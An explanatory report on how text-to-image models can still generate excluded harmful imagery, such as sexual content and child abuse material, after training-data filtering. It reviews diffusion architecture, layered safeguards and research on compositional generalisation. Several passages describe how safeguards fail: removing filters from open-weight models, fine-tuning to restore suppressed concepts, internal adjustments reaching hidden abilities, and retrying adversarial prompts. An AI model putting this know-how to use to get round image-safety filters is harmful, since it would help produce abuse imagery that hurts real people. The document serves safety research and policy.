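# Can image models produce harmful content they were never trained on, and who is responsible when safety filters fail?

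## What does it mean to exclude content from an image model?

A text-to-image model turns a written request, called a prompt, into a picture. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) puts the output of that company's tools alone at 4 billion images a week. Some users ask for harmful pictures, and developers and lawmakers worry most about child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual pictures of real people who never agreed to them.

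Developers try to keep harmful images out by removing examples from a model's training data and by placing filters around the finished model. Removing the examples doesn't guarantee that the model can't produce similar images, because image models do much more than copy, and training images are only one source of their abilities.

### How the models work

Training an image model starts with a collection of images, each paired with a caption. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), which describes a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, refers to billions of pairs. Most image models follow a three-part design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). That design became the basis of the Stable Diffusion models.

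One half of the autoencoder compresses an image into a small grid of numbers, called a latent, which keeps what the eye would notice and drops the rest. The other half expands a latent back into an image. The image-generating network sits between the two halves and works only on latents. The text encoder turns the caption or prompt into numbers and feeds them into that network, so that the text influences the image it generates.

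The image-generating network learns by cleaning up noise. During training, the developer's software adds random noise to a latent, and the network has to work out what that noise was, given the spoiled latent and the caption. Rombach and colleagues write the quantity to minimise as the average of

‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y))‖²

where ε is the noise, z_t the noisy latent, t the step (which fixes how much noise there is), y the caption, τ the text encoder and ε_θ the network's guess. Captions help with the guessing. If the caption mentions a dog, dog-like shapes are a better bet than boat-like ones, and over many examples the network picks up which shapes and textures go with which words.

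To make a new picture, the model runs the process starting from pure noise. *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (2025) describes the steps for Stable Diffusion: encode the prompt, start from a random latent, remove a little noise at a time (typically over 50 rounds), then expand the result into an image.

Developers rarely train all three parts together. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains that developers of such models usually take the text encoder from CLIP, an earlier model that links images with text, and freeze it, so that it does not change while the image-generating network learns. Qwen-Image uses an entire existing language model for the same purpose. When a developer announces that it has cleaned its training data, the cleaning often covers the data for only one of the three parts, and the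 other two keep whatever they learned elsewhere.

Some newer systems are built differently. OpenAI (2025) described the image generator inside ChatGPT as autoregressive, meaning that it produces a picture piece by piece, predicting each from the ones before. Nvidia's *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026) also relies on learned visual tokens, small units of a picture that a model can handle much as a language model handles words. Much of the research on removing content concerns the noise-removal design, and its results may not fully apply to these newer systems.

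### Concepts and data filtering

Saying precisely what it means to "remove" content requires defining that content. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) define a concept c as a yes-or-no property of images, such as "shows a person wearing glasses", together with a function L_c that returns "true" for every image with the property and "false" for every other.

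Let D be the full training set, and let D_c be all the image-caption pairs in D whose image makes L_c true. Data filtering means training the model on D \ D_c, the pairs in D whose images don't show the concept.

Applying this definition requires two choices, and a developer can get either wrong. The first is where the concept ends. Creţu and colleagues count as a child any depiction of a human under 18, including paintings, digital art and images of only part of a body, because a model could otherwise learn from drawings what the filter had removed from photographs. The second is how much of the model's usefulness to give up. Alex Nichol and colleagues once filtered out all images of people, and afterwards could not prompt their model for a picture of anyone. Few customers would want a model with that limitation. A narrower filter was less effective. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2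 left out images that scored high on an automatic measure of sexual content, but Creţu and colleagues report that other researchers later showed the models could still generate sexually explicit pictures.

In theory, L_c makes no errors, but nobody can afford to have humans inspect billions of images, so developers use a classifier instead. The developer therefore actually trains on D minus whatever the classifier flagged.

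### The safeguards, in order

Data filtering comes first. The Qwen-Image pipeline filters out sexual, violent and otherwise offensive images in the first of its seven stages of data preparation. *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026), a statement from Black Forest Labs, the company behind the FLUX image models, describes filtering out several categories of nude and pornographic material as well as known CSAM. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for software developers, distinguishes tools that match files against a list of already identified abuse images from classifiers meant to recognise new ones. Matching only finds known images, so detecting any others depends on a classifier, which can be wrong.

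After the main training, a developer can train the model further so that it stops responding to certain concepts. Researchers call this concept erasure. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) notes that most methods edit a finished model because retraining a large one from scratch is expensive. Some steer the image-generating network away from the concept, some weaken the link between the words of a prompt and parts of the picture, and some calculate the change to the model's parameters directly. According to *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026), tests of erased models show that many methods leave traces of the concept. "Suppression" is therefore a more accurate term than "erasure".

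The remaining safeguards operate outside the model. A prompt filter checks the request before the model generates an image, and an output filter checks the image before the user sees it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes both: a language model screens each request, and a second model, which OpenAI calls a monitor, examines all input text and images as well as the finished image.

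The last step is monitoring after release. On its own services, OpenAI matches files against known CSAM and runs a classifier on uploads to find new material, according to its *Combating online child sexual exploitation abuse*. Black Forest Labs says it may ban users who break its rules and that it sends takedown requests to websites and businesses that misuse its models.

Stacking safeguards like this is called defence in depth, and the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes it as the strategy that developers are adopting. A request that gets past one layer may still be blocked by the next, but only while the layers stay in place.

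### What publishing the weights removes

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training produces. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights on its own computers, and users send prompts to its service and get pictures back. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run the model on their own computer and alter it.

Developers lose control of the prompt filter and the output filter when they publish a model. Both are separate programs, and anyone running the model privately can leave them out. The output filter that accompanied Stable Diffusion, for example, has its own model card, CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker*. Black Forest Labs supplies filters with its open models and requires their use in the licence for its most capable ones, but people can ignore the licence. Developers can still search public websites for misuse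 and ask for takedowns, but they can't see what happens on private machines. Black Forest Labs concedes that if someone finds a weakness after release, nobody can fully withdraw the copies.

Data filtering and concept suppression still work after a model's weights are published, because their effects are in the weights themselves. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) call interventions at the training stage more durable for that reason. (Friedrich works at Black Forest Labs, which also contributed computing resources to the study.) But anyone who has the weights can train them further, which is called fine-tuning, and people have already fine-tuned several open image models to generate illegal content, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*. Black Forest Labs expects its suppression training to make this harder, but its published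 evaluation could not measure that directly.

Creţu and colleagues point out that some companies sell fine-tuning as a service, which lets customers change even a closed model without having its weights.

### How excluded content comes back

If a developer carefully filters its training data and the model still produces the excluded content, there are three explanations, which call for different remedies.

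A model may produce excluded content simply because the filter missed some images. Creţu and colleagues tested more than 20 automatic ways of detecting children in training images, and the best still missed over 6% of the images of children. In a dataset of billions, that leaves millions of pictures undetected. A better classifier would help, at least in principle.

Another explanation is that the model combines concepts it learned separately. United States law, as Creţu and colleagues quote it, defines CSAM as an image that depicts sexually explicit conduct and involves a person under 18. A dataset may contain many images with one of these properties but none with both, and a model trained on it may be able to combine the two. Filtering the dataset with a perfect CSAM classifier would not prevent this, because the dataset contains no CSAM. The developer would have to remove sexually explicit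 images, images of minors, or both, and each category includes many lawful images.

Content can also enter from outside the filtered dataset, for example through the text encoder. *Lens* (2026), a paper on another text-to-image model, reports that with a strong language model as its encoder, the image model handled prompts in languages missing from its own image-caption training. Nobody filtered those languages out on purpose, but an encoder can also supply meanings that were deliberately filtered out. Friedrich and colleagues trained the same image-generating network with three different encoders, each time on data from which they had removed every image that their classifier flagged as unsafe. On a set of prompts mostly intended to produce unsafe pictures, the share of unsafe results was 16.6% with the standard encoder, 14.7% with CLIP, and 9.6% with a version of CLIP altered to weaken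 unsafe meanings. So the encoder matters a good deal, but it can't explain all the unsafe results, because the rate did not fall when the researchers located the "unsafe" signal in the standard encoder's output and removed it.

Excluded content can also enter a model through later training. To simulate perfect filtering, Creţu and colleagues used a version of Stable Diffusion that predates Sprigatito, a Pokémon from November 2022, so the training data could not have included pictures of it. No prompt they tried produced an image of the character. After they fine-tuned the model on pictures of Sprigatito, 87 of 100 images showed it wearing glasses.

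That result is unsurprising, since the new pictures contained the missing concept. Friedrich and colleagues got a more surprising result when they fine-tuned their filtered model on a small set of attractive images that four safety classifiers had all passed as safe. The unsafe share rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. They tentatively suggest that the extra training made the model better at realistic pictures in general, including unsafe ones. If they are right, a developer can undo part of its own filtering when it is only trying to make the pictures more attractive.

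It is hard to tell from a single bad picture which route produced it, but an experiment can narrow down the possibilities. Friedrich and colleagues rebuilt their training set to keep only images that all four classifiers called safe. The unsafe share of outputs fell from 16.6% to 13.6%. Missed images seem to explain only a small part of the unsafe output in their study, and the researchers suspect that combination explains much of the rest. Their "unsafe" label covers weapons and disasters as well as nudity, so these percentages don't measure how often a model would produce anything illegal.

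### Three meanings of "can produce"

People who argue about whether a model "can produce" forbidden images are often talking about different things.

To say that a model can produce a picture may be a claim about the model alone, meaning that some prompt and some starting noise would yield the picture. In that sense, it is nearly impossible to prove that a model cannot produce it. Creţu and colleagues observe that current theory offers no proof, and that testing every prompt with every possible noise pattern is infeasible. The claim also applies to only one set of weights. The Stable Diffusion model in the Pokémon test apparently could not draw Sprigatito, but its fine-tuned copy could.

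The claim may instead be that a user who seeks the picture will get it. Whether that is true depends on the filters, the user's patience and skill, and whether the weights are public. The natural measure is the leak rate, the share of requests from a stated set that end with excluded content reaching the user. OpenAI reports that 1.09% of prompts written to provoke violations ended with one of its Images 2.5 models showing the user a forbidden picture, and it warns that the figure does not represent ordinary traffic. The figure is also an average over one fixed list of prompts, so it does not measure how likely a determined person is to succeed after repeated attempts.

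Finally, an ordinary user may get the content by accident from a harmless request. This can be very rare even where the other two are not. When Friedrich and colleagues gave their filtered model 1,000 harmless prompts, their classifier flagged 12 of the images, which they attributed to classifier error. On 9,000 prompts designed to elicit unsafe images, it flagged 18.3%. Models trained on more unsafe data did no worse on the harmless prompts, so a company that tested only everyday requests could have missed the effect of filtering.

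A sample of 1,000 can't rule out rare accidents, though. At 4 billion images a week, an accident that happens once in a million images would happen about 4,000 times a week.

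## How can a model draw something it was never shown?

Excluded content can come back in several ways, and combination is the hardest to prevent by filtering. It relies on what researchers call compositional generalisation, the ability to combine concepts that the model saw only separately in training. Researchers mostly study this with coloured shapes, because they can then control exactly which pictures the model trains on and check what it draws with a short program.

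Take a training set with three shapes in three colours, and thousands of pictures of every pairing except one:

| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | included | included | included |
| Square | included | included | included |
| Triangle | included | included | left out |

This training set contains plenty of triangles and plenty of blue, but no blue triangles. If someone asks for one, a model trained on the set might draw something close, such as a green triangle or a blue square, or it might draw an actual blue triangle.

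*Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models* (Aparicio Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh, 2025) defines this situation exactly. A combination of concepts (f₁, …, f_m) is "compositionally out-of-distribution" if no training image shows the whole combination, but for every f_j some training image has f_j in the jth place. Here f₁ is the shape and f₂ the colour, so the blue triangle qualifies because the training images still include other triangles and other blue shapes. If the developer had deleted the whole blue column, the blue triangle would not qualify, because no training image would show blue.

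### Why the ability arrives suddenly

Much of the current thinking goes back to *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023). The paper studied diffusion models, the noise-removing kind described earlier, using pictures that varied in shape, colour and size. Each property had two values, making eight kinds of picture. The models trained on four: the large red circle and the three kinds that differ from it in a single property. The small blue triangle differs from every picture in that training set in at least two properties.

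The models learned to draw the training pictures first. Around the 20th pass through the data, they began to draw kinds of picture that differed from the training set in one property, and around the 40th they quite suddenly began to draw small blue triangles. Colour had held them back, because most of the training pictures were red. The models could draw rough shapes and sizes by the fourth pass, but their output leaned heavily towards red until about the tenth.

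Okawa and colleagues explain the jump by multiplication. To draw a small blue triangle, a model has to get the size, the colour and the shape right in the same picture. If it manages each of them half the time, independently, it manages all three only an eighth of the time. Their toy version supposes that a model has a chance p of picking up any one skill at each training step, and never loses a skill once it has it. After t steps, the probability that it has all n skills is

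P(n) = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

With p = 0.05, a model has any single skill with probability 64% after 20 steps and 95% after 60. It has all three skills with probability 26% after 20 steps and 87% after 60, so the combination is much less likely than a single skill at first but almost as likely later.

The change looks sudden partly because the scoring is all-or-nothing. When Okawa and colleagues plotted a measure that gives partial credit for each property, it rose smoothly. All-or-nothing scoring still makes sense for excluded content, because only the full combination is forbidden. A developer who tests a half-trained model may therefore find no forbidden combinations and learn little about the finished model.

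The formula applies only when a model can learn each skill separately, which some training sets make impossible. Okawa and colleagues trained another model on four of the eight kinds, but this time the only small objects were triangles. When they asked it for small circles, it drew small triangles, because nothing in its training had separated being small from being a triangle. Fine-tuning on the missing kinds did not fix this, because the new pictures overwrote things the model had previously got right.

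### Abilities that ordinary requests miss

A model that fails to draw a combination on request may still be able to draw it. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained models on images of large red, large blue and small red circles, but no small blue ones, and tested the models at many points during training. With ordinary requests, models from some of the five training runs drew small blue circles almost perfectly after about 8,000 steps, and others failed.

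The researchers then tried two separate methods on earlier versions of the same models: adjusting the numbers inside the network and exaggerating the colour in the request. From about 6,000 training steps onward, either method produced small blue circles in every run. At that stage, the models seem to have still lacked a working connection between the request and an ability they already had. When Park and colleagues replaced the part of an earlier version that processes requests with the same part from a finished model, the earlier version could also draw the circles from an ordinary request.

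The researchers trained a model on photographs of celebrities but left out women wearing hats. Ordinary requests failed to produce any images of them over two million training steps, but adjusting the model internally did.

Incomplete captions can cause this kind of failure. Park and colleagues withheld blue triangles from training, as in the table above, and deleted the word "red" from a growing share of the captions on red triangles. With complete captions, the model drew a blue triangle when asked. As more captions lost the word, the triangle turned purple and eventually red. Park and colleagues suggest that something similar happens with strawberries, because captions rarely mention that a strawberry is red. When they asked a leading image model of the time for a yellow strawberry, it drew a red one.

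Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues have since tested the limits of hidden abilities. They used images of red, green and blue circles, triangles and squares, with one shape partly covering another, and degraded the training data in controlled ways. Ordinary requests quickly became unreliable, but internal adjustments kept working even when the data was quite poor. A concept became reachable once the number of examples passed a low threshold, which was similar across concepts. The clear exception was a concept that the captions left out, which the models could not separate from the rest of the picture.

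So a test based on typed requests can understate what a model's weights make possible. This matters most for open-weight models, since adjusting a network's internal numbers requires access to them. Park and colleagues caution that their evidence comes mainly from very simple synthetic pictures, and that real concepts are often hierarchical or relational.

### What has to happen inside the network

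Neither of those early papers explains why one model combines concepts while another trained on the same pictures does not. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (Bradley, 2025) proposes an explanation and tests it through intervention.

At each step of noise removal, the network in effect calculates, for every pixel, which change would make the picture more probable given the request. This quantity is the score. Bradley's question is how much of the picture, and how much of the request, the score at one pixel depends on. The scores are "local conditional scores" if, at every pixel i,

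s(x | c)(i) = ∇ log p(x_N | c_L)(i)

where x is the noisy picture, c the full request, N a limited set of pixels relevant to pixel i, and L the few parts of the request relevant to it. Bradley proves that, for suitable choices of N and L, scores take this form exactly when the picture splits into separate regions, each governed by one part of the request and independent of the others.

The experiments used computer-rendered scenes of simple objects, and the requests specified where the objects should go. The models trained on scenes with few objects and then had to draw more. The first three models below had the same architecture and training pictures and differed only in how the request described the scene. The numbers are the most objects each model could draw.

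| How the request gives positions | Trained on 1–3 objects | Trained on 1–5 objects |
|---|---|---|
| A map marking every object | 7 | 10 |
| A map marking one object only | 2 | 3 |
| A list of every object's position | 3 | 6 |
| A map marking one object only, with locality built into the network | 9 | 10 |

Bradley counted a model as able to manage a number of objects if it sometimes succeeded, which is a lenient standard, but the differences are still large. The model that reached seven had local conditional scores, and the two that failed did not. To test whether local scores caused the difference, Bradley took the failing design in the second row, kept its data and request format, and changed the network so that its scores had to be local. The last row shows that its limit rose from two objects to nine. The same change raised the list-based model's limit from three to nine.

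The result makes intuitive sense. If the network removes noise around each spot using only the spot's surroundings and the instruction for it, a scene with seven objects amounts to seven small problems that it can already solve. A network that uses the whole layout would instead have to handle an arrangement unlike anything in its training.

A blue triangle is a harder case, because "blue" and "triangle" apply to the same pixels. Most of the combinations that worry developers are hard for the same reason, since they involve two properties of one person. Bradley extends the theory to these cases by looking for separation among a network's internal features instead of regions of the picture, but the evidence is thinner. In SDXL, a widely used Stable Diffusion model, the internal effects of two concepts of the same type (two animals, say) were more similar than those of an animal and an art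 style, with similarities of 0.41–0.47 against 0.27–0.33. This fits the idea that the network handles content and style partly independently, but doesn't prove it, because the test checks a necessary condition, not a sufficient one. Bradley calls the SDXL results only suggestive.

Nobody outside the developer knows exactly which pictures SDXL trained on, so a combination that seems new might have been among them. Bradley therefore repeated the analysis on a model with a known training set and found a similar pattern. That model could draw a cow jumping over a candlestick, a combination that was definitely not in its training pictures.

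### Variety counts for more than volume

The best measurements of how much a model must see before it can draw the missing combinations come from *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (Sethi, Zeng and colleagues, November 2026). The researchers enlarged the grid to four shapes and eight colours, for 32 combinations. They kept the training set at about 15,000 images and varied how many of the combinations it covered.

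Models trained on 8 of the 32 combinations drew the missing ones correctly 38% of the time. This rose to 90% with 16 combinations and 100% with 24. The models that scored 100% had seen fewer examples of each combination, about 625 compared with 1,875 for the models trained on 8. Increasing the total from 5,000 images to 15,000 without adding combinations brought no consistent gain. In every larger grid tested, with up to eight shapes and sixteen colours, the models drew all the missing combinations once the shapes had appeared in an average of six colours each.

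With fewer combinations, the results depended a lot on luck, which the averages don't show. At 8 combinations, the standard deviation across the three training runs was as large as the average. At 16, the runs ranged from 69% to 100%, and at 24 all three scored 100%.

*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) had already reported the same principle for models that recognise images. The paper also reports that many plausible pairings of objects and attributes are rare or absent in LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million web images. Real training sets therefore lack many combinations, and a model that could handle none of the missing ones would be of little use.

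Sethi and colleagues' results also change how one should read the 2023 experiments. In the tiny grid of Okawa and colleagues, the choice of training kinds decided between success and failure. In the larger grid, five random choices of 16 combinations gave 100% four times and 87.5% once, so the number of combinations mattered more than which ones they were. (Every shape and every colour did appear at least once.)

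A developer who filters a forbidden combination out of the training data leaves the neighbouring combinations in place. Of the conditions that Sethi and colleagues tested, this most resembles the ones in which the models produced every missing combination. They say it remains open how far findings from coloured shapes apply to natural images, but their work gives no reason to expect that removing only the forbidden combination would stop a model from producing it.

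### What combining cannot supply

Filling gaps in the training data is different from going beyond it. Sethi and colleagues trained models on circles with radii from 5 to 20 pixels and asked for larger ones. The models could draw circles with radii up to 24 pixels but failed from 27 onwards. Increasing the training set from 10,000 images to 80,000 made no real difference.

Models also do worse with concepts that are rare in their training data. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts occurred in five training sets and compared the counts with the performance of 34 models, 24 of which generate images. Performance rose in a straight line with the logarithm of frequency, so if going from 1,000 pictures of something to 10,000 adds five points to a score, going from 10,000 to 100,000 adds only five more. Over two-thirds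 of the concepts were very rare. When the researchers asked three image models to draw some of the rarest, the models often drew the wrong thing or, as with the ocarina (a small wind instrument), nothing recognisable.

These are correlations, and the image models are now old. To rule out the possibility that common concepts score well only because the training set contains near-copies of the test images, the researchers removed the 50 million most similar images from one training set. The pattern still held for the recognition model they tested. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) reports a similar pattern for combinations. How often individual objects appeared in the training data of CLIP, the image-text model, predicted how well it handled groups of objects that had never appeared together in that data.

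Okawa and colleagues argued that developers may not need perfect filtering to stop a model from learning a concept, as long as the examples that slip through stay below a critical number. But that number can be low. In their small experiment, the model needed about ten pictures to learn one colour. Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, estimated that versions of Stable Diffusion needed between 200 and 600 training images, out of billions, to imitate a particular face or art style. They compared people and artists with different numbers of training images instead of training new models, so their estimate assumes that one face or style is about as easy to learn as another.

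Filtering could realistically reduce the training images of one private person's face to a few hundred, but not those of a common subject such as children. In a web-scale dataset, even the best detector that Creţu and colleagues tested would miss far more images of children than that.

If a developer does delete the blue column, combining the remaining shapes and colours won't bring blue back. *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for building unseen coloured digits and faces from what a trained model already holds, but even this method requires the model to have learned the component parts.

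The best demonstration of a missing component, and of how easily someone can restore it, is an image model trained on almost no art. In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) filtered a photograph collection down to about 9 million pictures and trained the autoencoder and the image-generating network on them from scratch. They used a text encoder trained only on text, so that it could not bring in any visual knowledge of painting. When they inspected 10,000 of the filtered pictures by hand, they found no paintings, but 71 contained some other art, mostly sculptures, logos and installations. At that rate the full set would hold about 65,000 such pictures, so it is only approximately art-free.

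The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 9 to 50 paintings by each of 17 artists, one artist at a time. In a user study, 76% of participants preferred its imitations to those Stable Diffusion 1.4 made when prompted with the artist's name, although Stable Diffusion had probably trained on more than 190 million images containing art.

The researchers also tried a method that copies the style of a reference picture without further training. It worked very well on Stable Diffusion, where participants usually preferred its results to those of the fine-tuned model. Its style-similarity score was 0.47 there, but only 0.22 on the photograph-only model. That model had too little knowledge of painting to copy a style from a reference picture alone, but it could do so after training on a couple of dozen paintings.

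Ren and colleagues traced which training pictures had most influenced some of the imitations. For examples in the styles of Matisse and Lichtenstein, the top matches were ordinary photographs. Vivid colours and organic shapes occur in the world as well as in paintings, so the photographs already contained much of what the model needed. Removing every picture with a given label doesn't necessarily remove the visual features that make up those pictures. Ren and colleagues conclude that restricting training data may not be enough to protect artists' styles.

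### When "reliably" is the right word

Image models reliably combine what they have learned about coloured shapes when both parts are common in training, the captions name them, and each part appears with many different partners. A forbidden combination of two ordinary, often photographed properties probably comes close to meeting these conditions.

Models often fail at combinations that depend on an exact number or an unusual relation. Even with three-quarters of the combinations in training, Sethi and colleagues' models got the shape right only 10% of the time when they had to combine shape with number, mostly because the objects ran into each other. The researchers also tested eight finished text-to-image models. The best of them, FLUX.2 klein, put objects in the right place 89% of the time but drew the right number only 58% of the time, and none of the eight followed instructions about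 size. *SEDGE* (2026), a paper on generating unfamiliar combinations, found that other recent models, including Qwen-Image, often had trouble with requests such as a peacock eating ice cream, and sometimes drew the peacock only touching the ice cream.

For a part that is truly missing, "reliably" is simply wrong, at least until someone fine-tunes the model.

However, a model that only sometimes gets a combination right can still be a safety problem, because users can keep trying. If each attempt is independent and has a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is about 65%.

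## Does removing harmful images from training stop a model producing them?

An early attempt at filtering worked. In *GLIDE*, Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021) tuned a classifier to miss fewer than 1% of pictures of people, and a manual check of 1,024 samples found none that it had missed. OpenAI trained a small model for public release on the remaining pictures, and even adversarial prompts never made it produce a recognisable human.

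That result held only when the model was used alone. CLIP can steer another model by scoring how well a half-finished picture matches the request. When the researchers paired GLIDE with a public CLIP model trained on unfiltered data, the pair produced some recognisable facial expressions and some hateful imagery. A different public image model did about as well with the same CLIP model, so GLIDE added little to what people could already do. But the filter had covered only GLIDE's training data, and CLIP had learned about faces from its own.

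Stability AI tried something less drastic in late 2022. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release* describes removing adult content from the training data and leaving people in. The company's founder, Emad Mostaque, thought an open model shouldn't know about both children and sexual content, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*: "So get rid of the kids or get rid of the NSFW." (NSFW stands for "not safe for work".)

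Filtering the training images only partly stopped Stable Diffusion from producing nudity. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) ran 4,703 prompts from a benchmark of inappropriate requests through version 1.4 and the filtered version 2.0. An automatic nudity detector found exposed body parts in 796 images from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0. *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* (2025) reports that version 2.1 also produced nudity.

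Even the fall from 796 to 417 is hard to attribute to the filter, because Stability AI replaced the text encoder at the same time. Mostaque told users that the new model could no longer imitate certain artists because the new encoder recognized fewer of them, and that the company had not deleted the artists' work. The encoder may have reduced nudity in the same way. While preparing DALL·E 2, OpenAI made a cleaner comparison by training two versions of GLIDE that differed only in the filtering. It found that the filtered version generally produced less explicit and graphic content, but gave no figures.

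### Seven training sets

Friedrich and colleagues tested the effect of removing harmful images in *No Safe Dose*, which they published in May 2026 and revised in November. They started with 7.9 million captioned images. LlavaGuard, an automatic safety classifier, flagged about 96,000 (1.2%) as unsafe, using nine categories of harm. The researchers made seven training sets by removing, repeating or sampling images, then trained the same model from scratch on each for the same number of steps.

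Each model then generated 10,000 images, 1,000 from safe prompts and 9,000 from adversarial prompts (1,000 for each of the nine categories). LlavaGuard evaluated the images.

| Training set | Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe training images, counting repeats | Unsafe share of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.9 million, flagged images removed | 0% | 0 | 16.6% |
| 7.9 million, as found | 1.2% | 96,000 | 20.6% |
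| 8.2 million, flagged images repeated | 5% | 412,000 | 25.5% |
| 8.6 million, flagged images repeated more | 9.6% | 829,000 | 26.4% |
| 1 million, random sample | 1.2% | 12,000 | 21.5% |
| 100,000, random sample | 1.2% | 1,200 | 23.5% |
| 1 million, with every flagged image | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% |

Removing every flagged image from the training data reduces a model's unsafe output, but about four-fifths of it remains. Friedrich and colleagues call this remainder the floor.

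The harm levels off as the training data gets worse. The researchers fitted a curve to the seven results,

q(p) = 16.6 + 10.6 · p^1.16 / (1.2^1.16 + p^1.16)

where p is the unsafe percentage of the training images and q the unsafe percentage of the outputs. At p = 1.2, the level in the original data, the model already shows half of all the damage that unsafe images can add. On this curve, a classifier that caught nine in ten of those images would bring the rate down to about 17.3%, so an imperfect filter gets most of the available benefit. With four fitted numbers and only seven points, though, the curve is a convenient description and nothing more.

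The number of unsafe images and their proportion normally rise together, but proportion seems to be what matters. The training set in the last row of the table has the same 96,000 unsafe images as the one in the second row but far fewer safe ones, and its model did much worse (26.2% against 20.6%). The random sample of 1 million has an eighth as many unsafe images as the full set, in the same proportion, and its model did about the same. The 100,000-image set is an exception, which the researchers attribute to its lack of variety.

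Because every model trained for the same number of steps, the model in the last row saw each unsafe image about eight times as often as the model in the second row, which had the same unsafe images. To check whether this repetition explained the difference, Friedrich and colleagues trained another model on data that was 0.6% unsafe for twice as long. Its unsafe rate stayed near 18.4% throughout the extra training. This supports the proportion of unsafe images as the explanation, but it is a single training run.

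Luck in training matters more than the table suggests. When the researchers trained five copies of the filtered model and had each draw the full set of pictures five times, the results ran from 11.4% to 20.1%, with an average of 17.7%. Five copies of the unfiltered model averaged 21.8%. Every filtered copy averaged below every unfiltered one, so the benefit of filtering is real, but a gap of two or three points between two single runs means very little. (The published grids also have an oddity: for both models, the first row and the first column contain identical figures in the same order. That looks like a copying error, so the exact range deserves some caution.)

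Model size made almost no difference. Tripling the number of parameters gave 16.3% with filtering and 19.7% without.

### Is filtering free?

Friedrich and colleagues found that filtering did not reduce image quality. The filtered model scored 28.1 on FID and the unfiltered one scored 27.9. FID compares the overall statistics of generated pictures with those of real ones, and lower is better. Scores for matching the caption and for predicted human preference also barely changed.

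Stability AI acknowledged in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that the version 2.0 filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", which made it harder for the model to draw people. Users complained, and a few weeks later the company released version 2.1 with a looser filter.

OpenAI found that filtering can also skew the remaining data towards men. Its filters for DALL·E 2 removed roughly 5% of the data, and most of what they removed broke no rule. OpenAI chose to remove too much rather than too little because teaching a model something later is easier than removing what it has learned. But the filters cut captions containing the word "woman" by 14% and captions containing "man" by only 6%, probably in part because web images more often sexualise women. OpenAI's filtered GLIDE model produced almost nothing but men when prompted for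 a CEO. OpenAI corrected much of the imbalance by giving extra weight to some of the remaining images.

These findings are compatible. Friedrich and colleagues removed only 1.2% of their images, and average quality scores can stay the same while a model produces fewer images of women. Their result shows that a light filter need not make pictures worse overall, but a strict one could still have drawbacks.

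### Only some users would notice

Filtering showed a benefit only on adversarial prompts, where the unsafe rate was 18.3% for the filtered model, 22.8% for the unfiltered model and 28.2% for the model trained on 5% unsafe data. On safe prompts, the rate was between 0.5% and 1.5% for all seven models.

Friedrich and colleagues say filtering reduced the adversarial risk by about ten points, or 35%. That compares the filtered model with one trained on the 5% set, which they had deliberately made worse. Compared with a model trained on the original data, filtering reduced the risk by 4.5 points, or about a fifth.

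In the first version of the paper, Friedrich and colleagues reported a "17-fold amplification" because 1.2% unsafe training data led to 20.6% unsafe outputs. This comparison is misleading, because the 1.2% is a share of ordinary training images, while the 20.6% comes from a test in which nine in ten prompts were meant to provoke unsafe pictures. On safe prompts, 0.9% of the same model's outputs were unsafe, which is below the 1.2% in its training data, so there was no amplification. The ratio also can't be applied sensibly to the filtered model, because its share of unsafe training images is zero and its amplification would be infinite.

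Many of the adversarial prompts, however, came from sites such as Civitai, where people share image models and prompts, so they partly reflect what real users ask for. Most of the prompts that contribute to the floor produce unsafe pictures only some of the time. When 256 of the test prompts were run 16 times each on a filtered model, 57% never gave an unsafe picture, 2% always did, and 40% did on some attempts, so retrying a prompt from that last group is often enough to get one.

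### Why nudity follows the data more than hate does

Filtering works better on some kinds of harm than on others. The table gives each category's share of the flagged training images and the percentage of all outputs that LlavaGuard put in that category.

| Category | Share of flagged training images | Outputs, filtered | Outputs, as found | Outputs, 9.6% unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 27.9% | 2.71% | 4.54% | 5.07% |
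| Sexual content | 13.7% | 2.39% | 3.20% | 3.88% |
| Violence | 14.3% | 4.98% | 5.47% | 7.11% |
| Weapons and drugs | 37.5% | 2.92% | 3.72% | 3.68% |
| Hate | 3.2% | 0.57% | 0.45% | 1.21% |
| Self-harm | 0.2% | 0.23% | 0.18% | 0.60% |

Across the seven models, nudity and sexual content correlated almost perfectly with the unsafe share of the training data. Hate and self-harm content showed no significant relationship with it.

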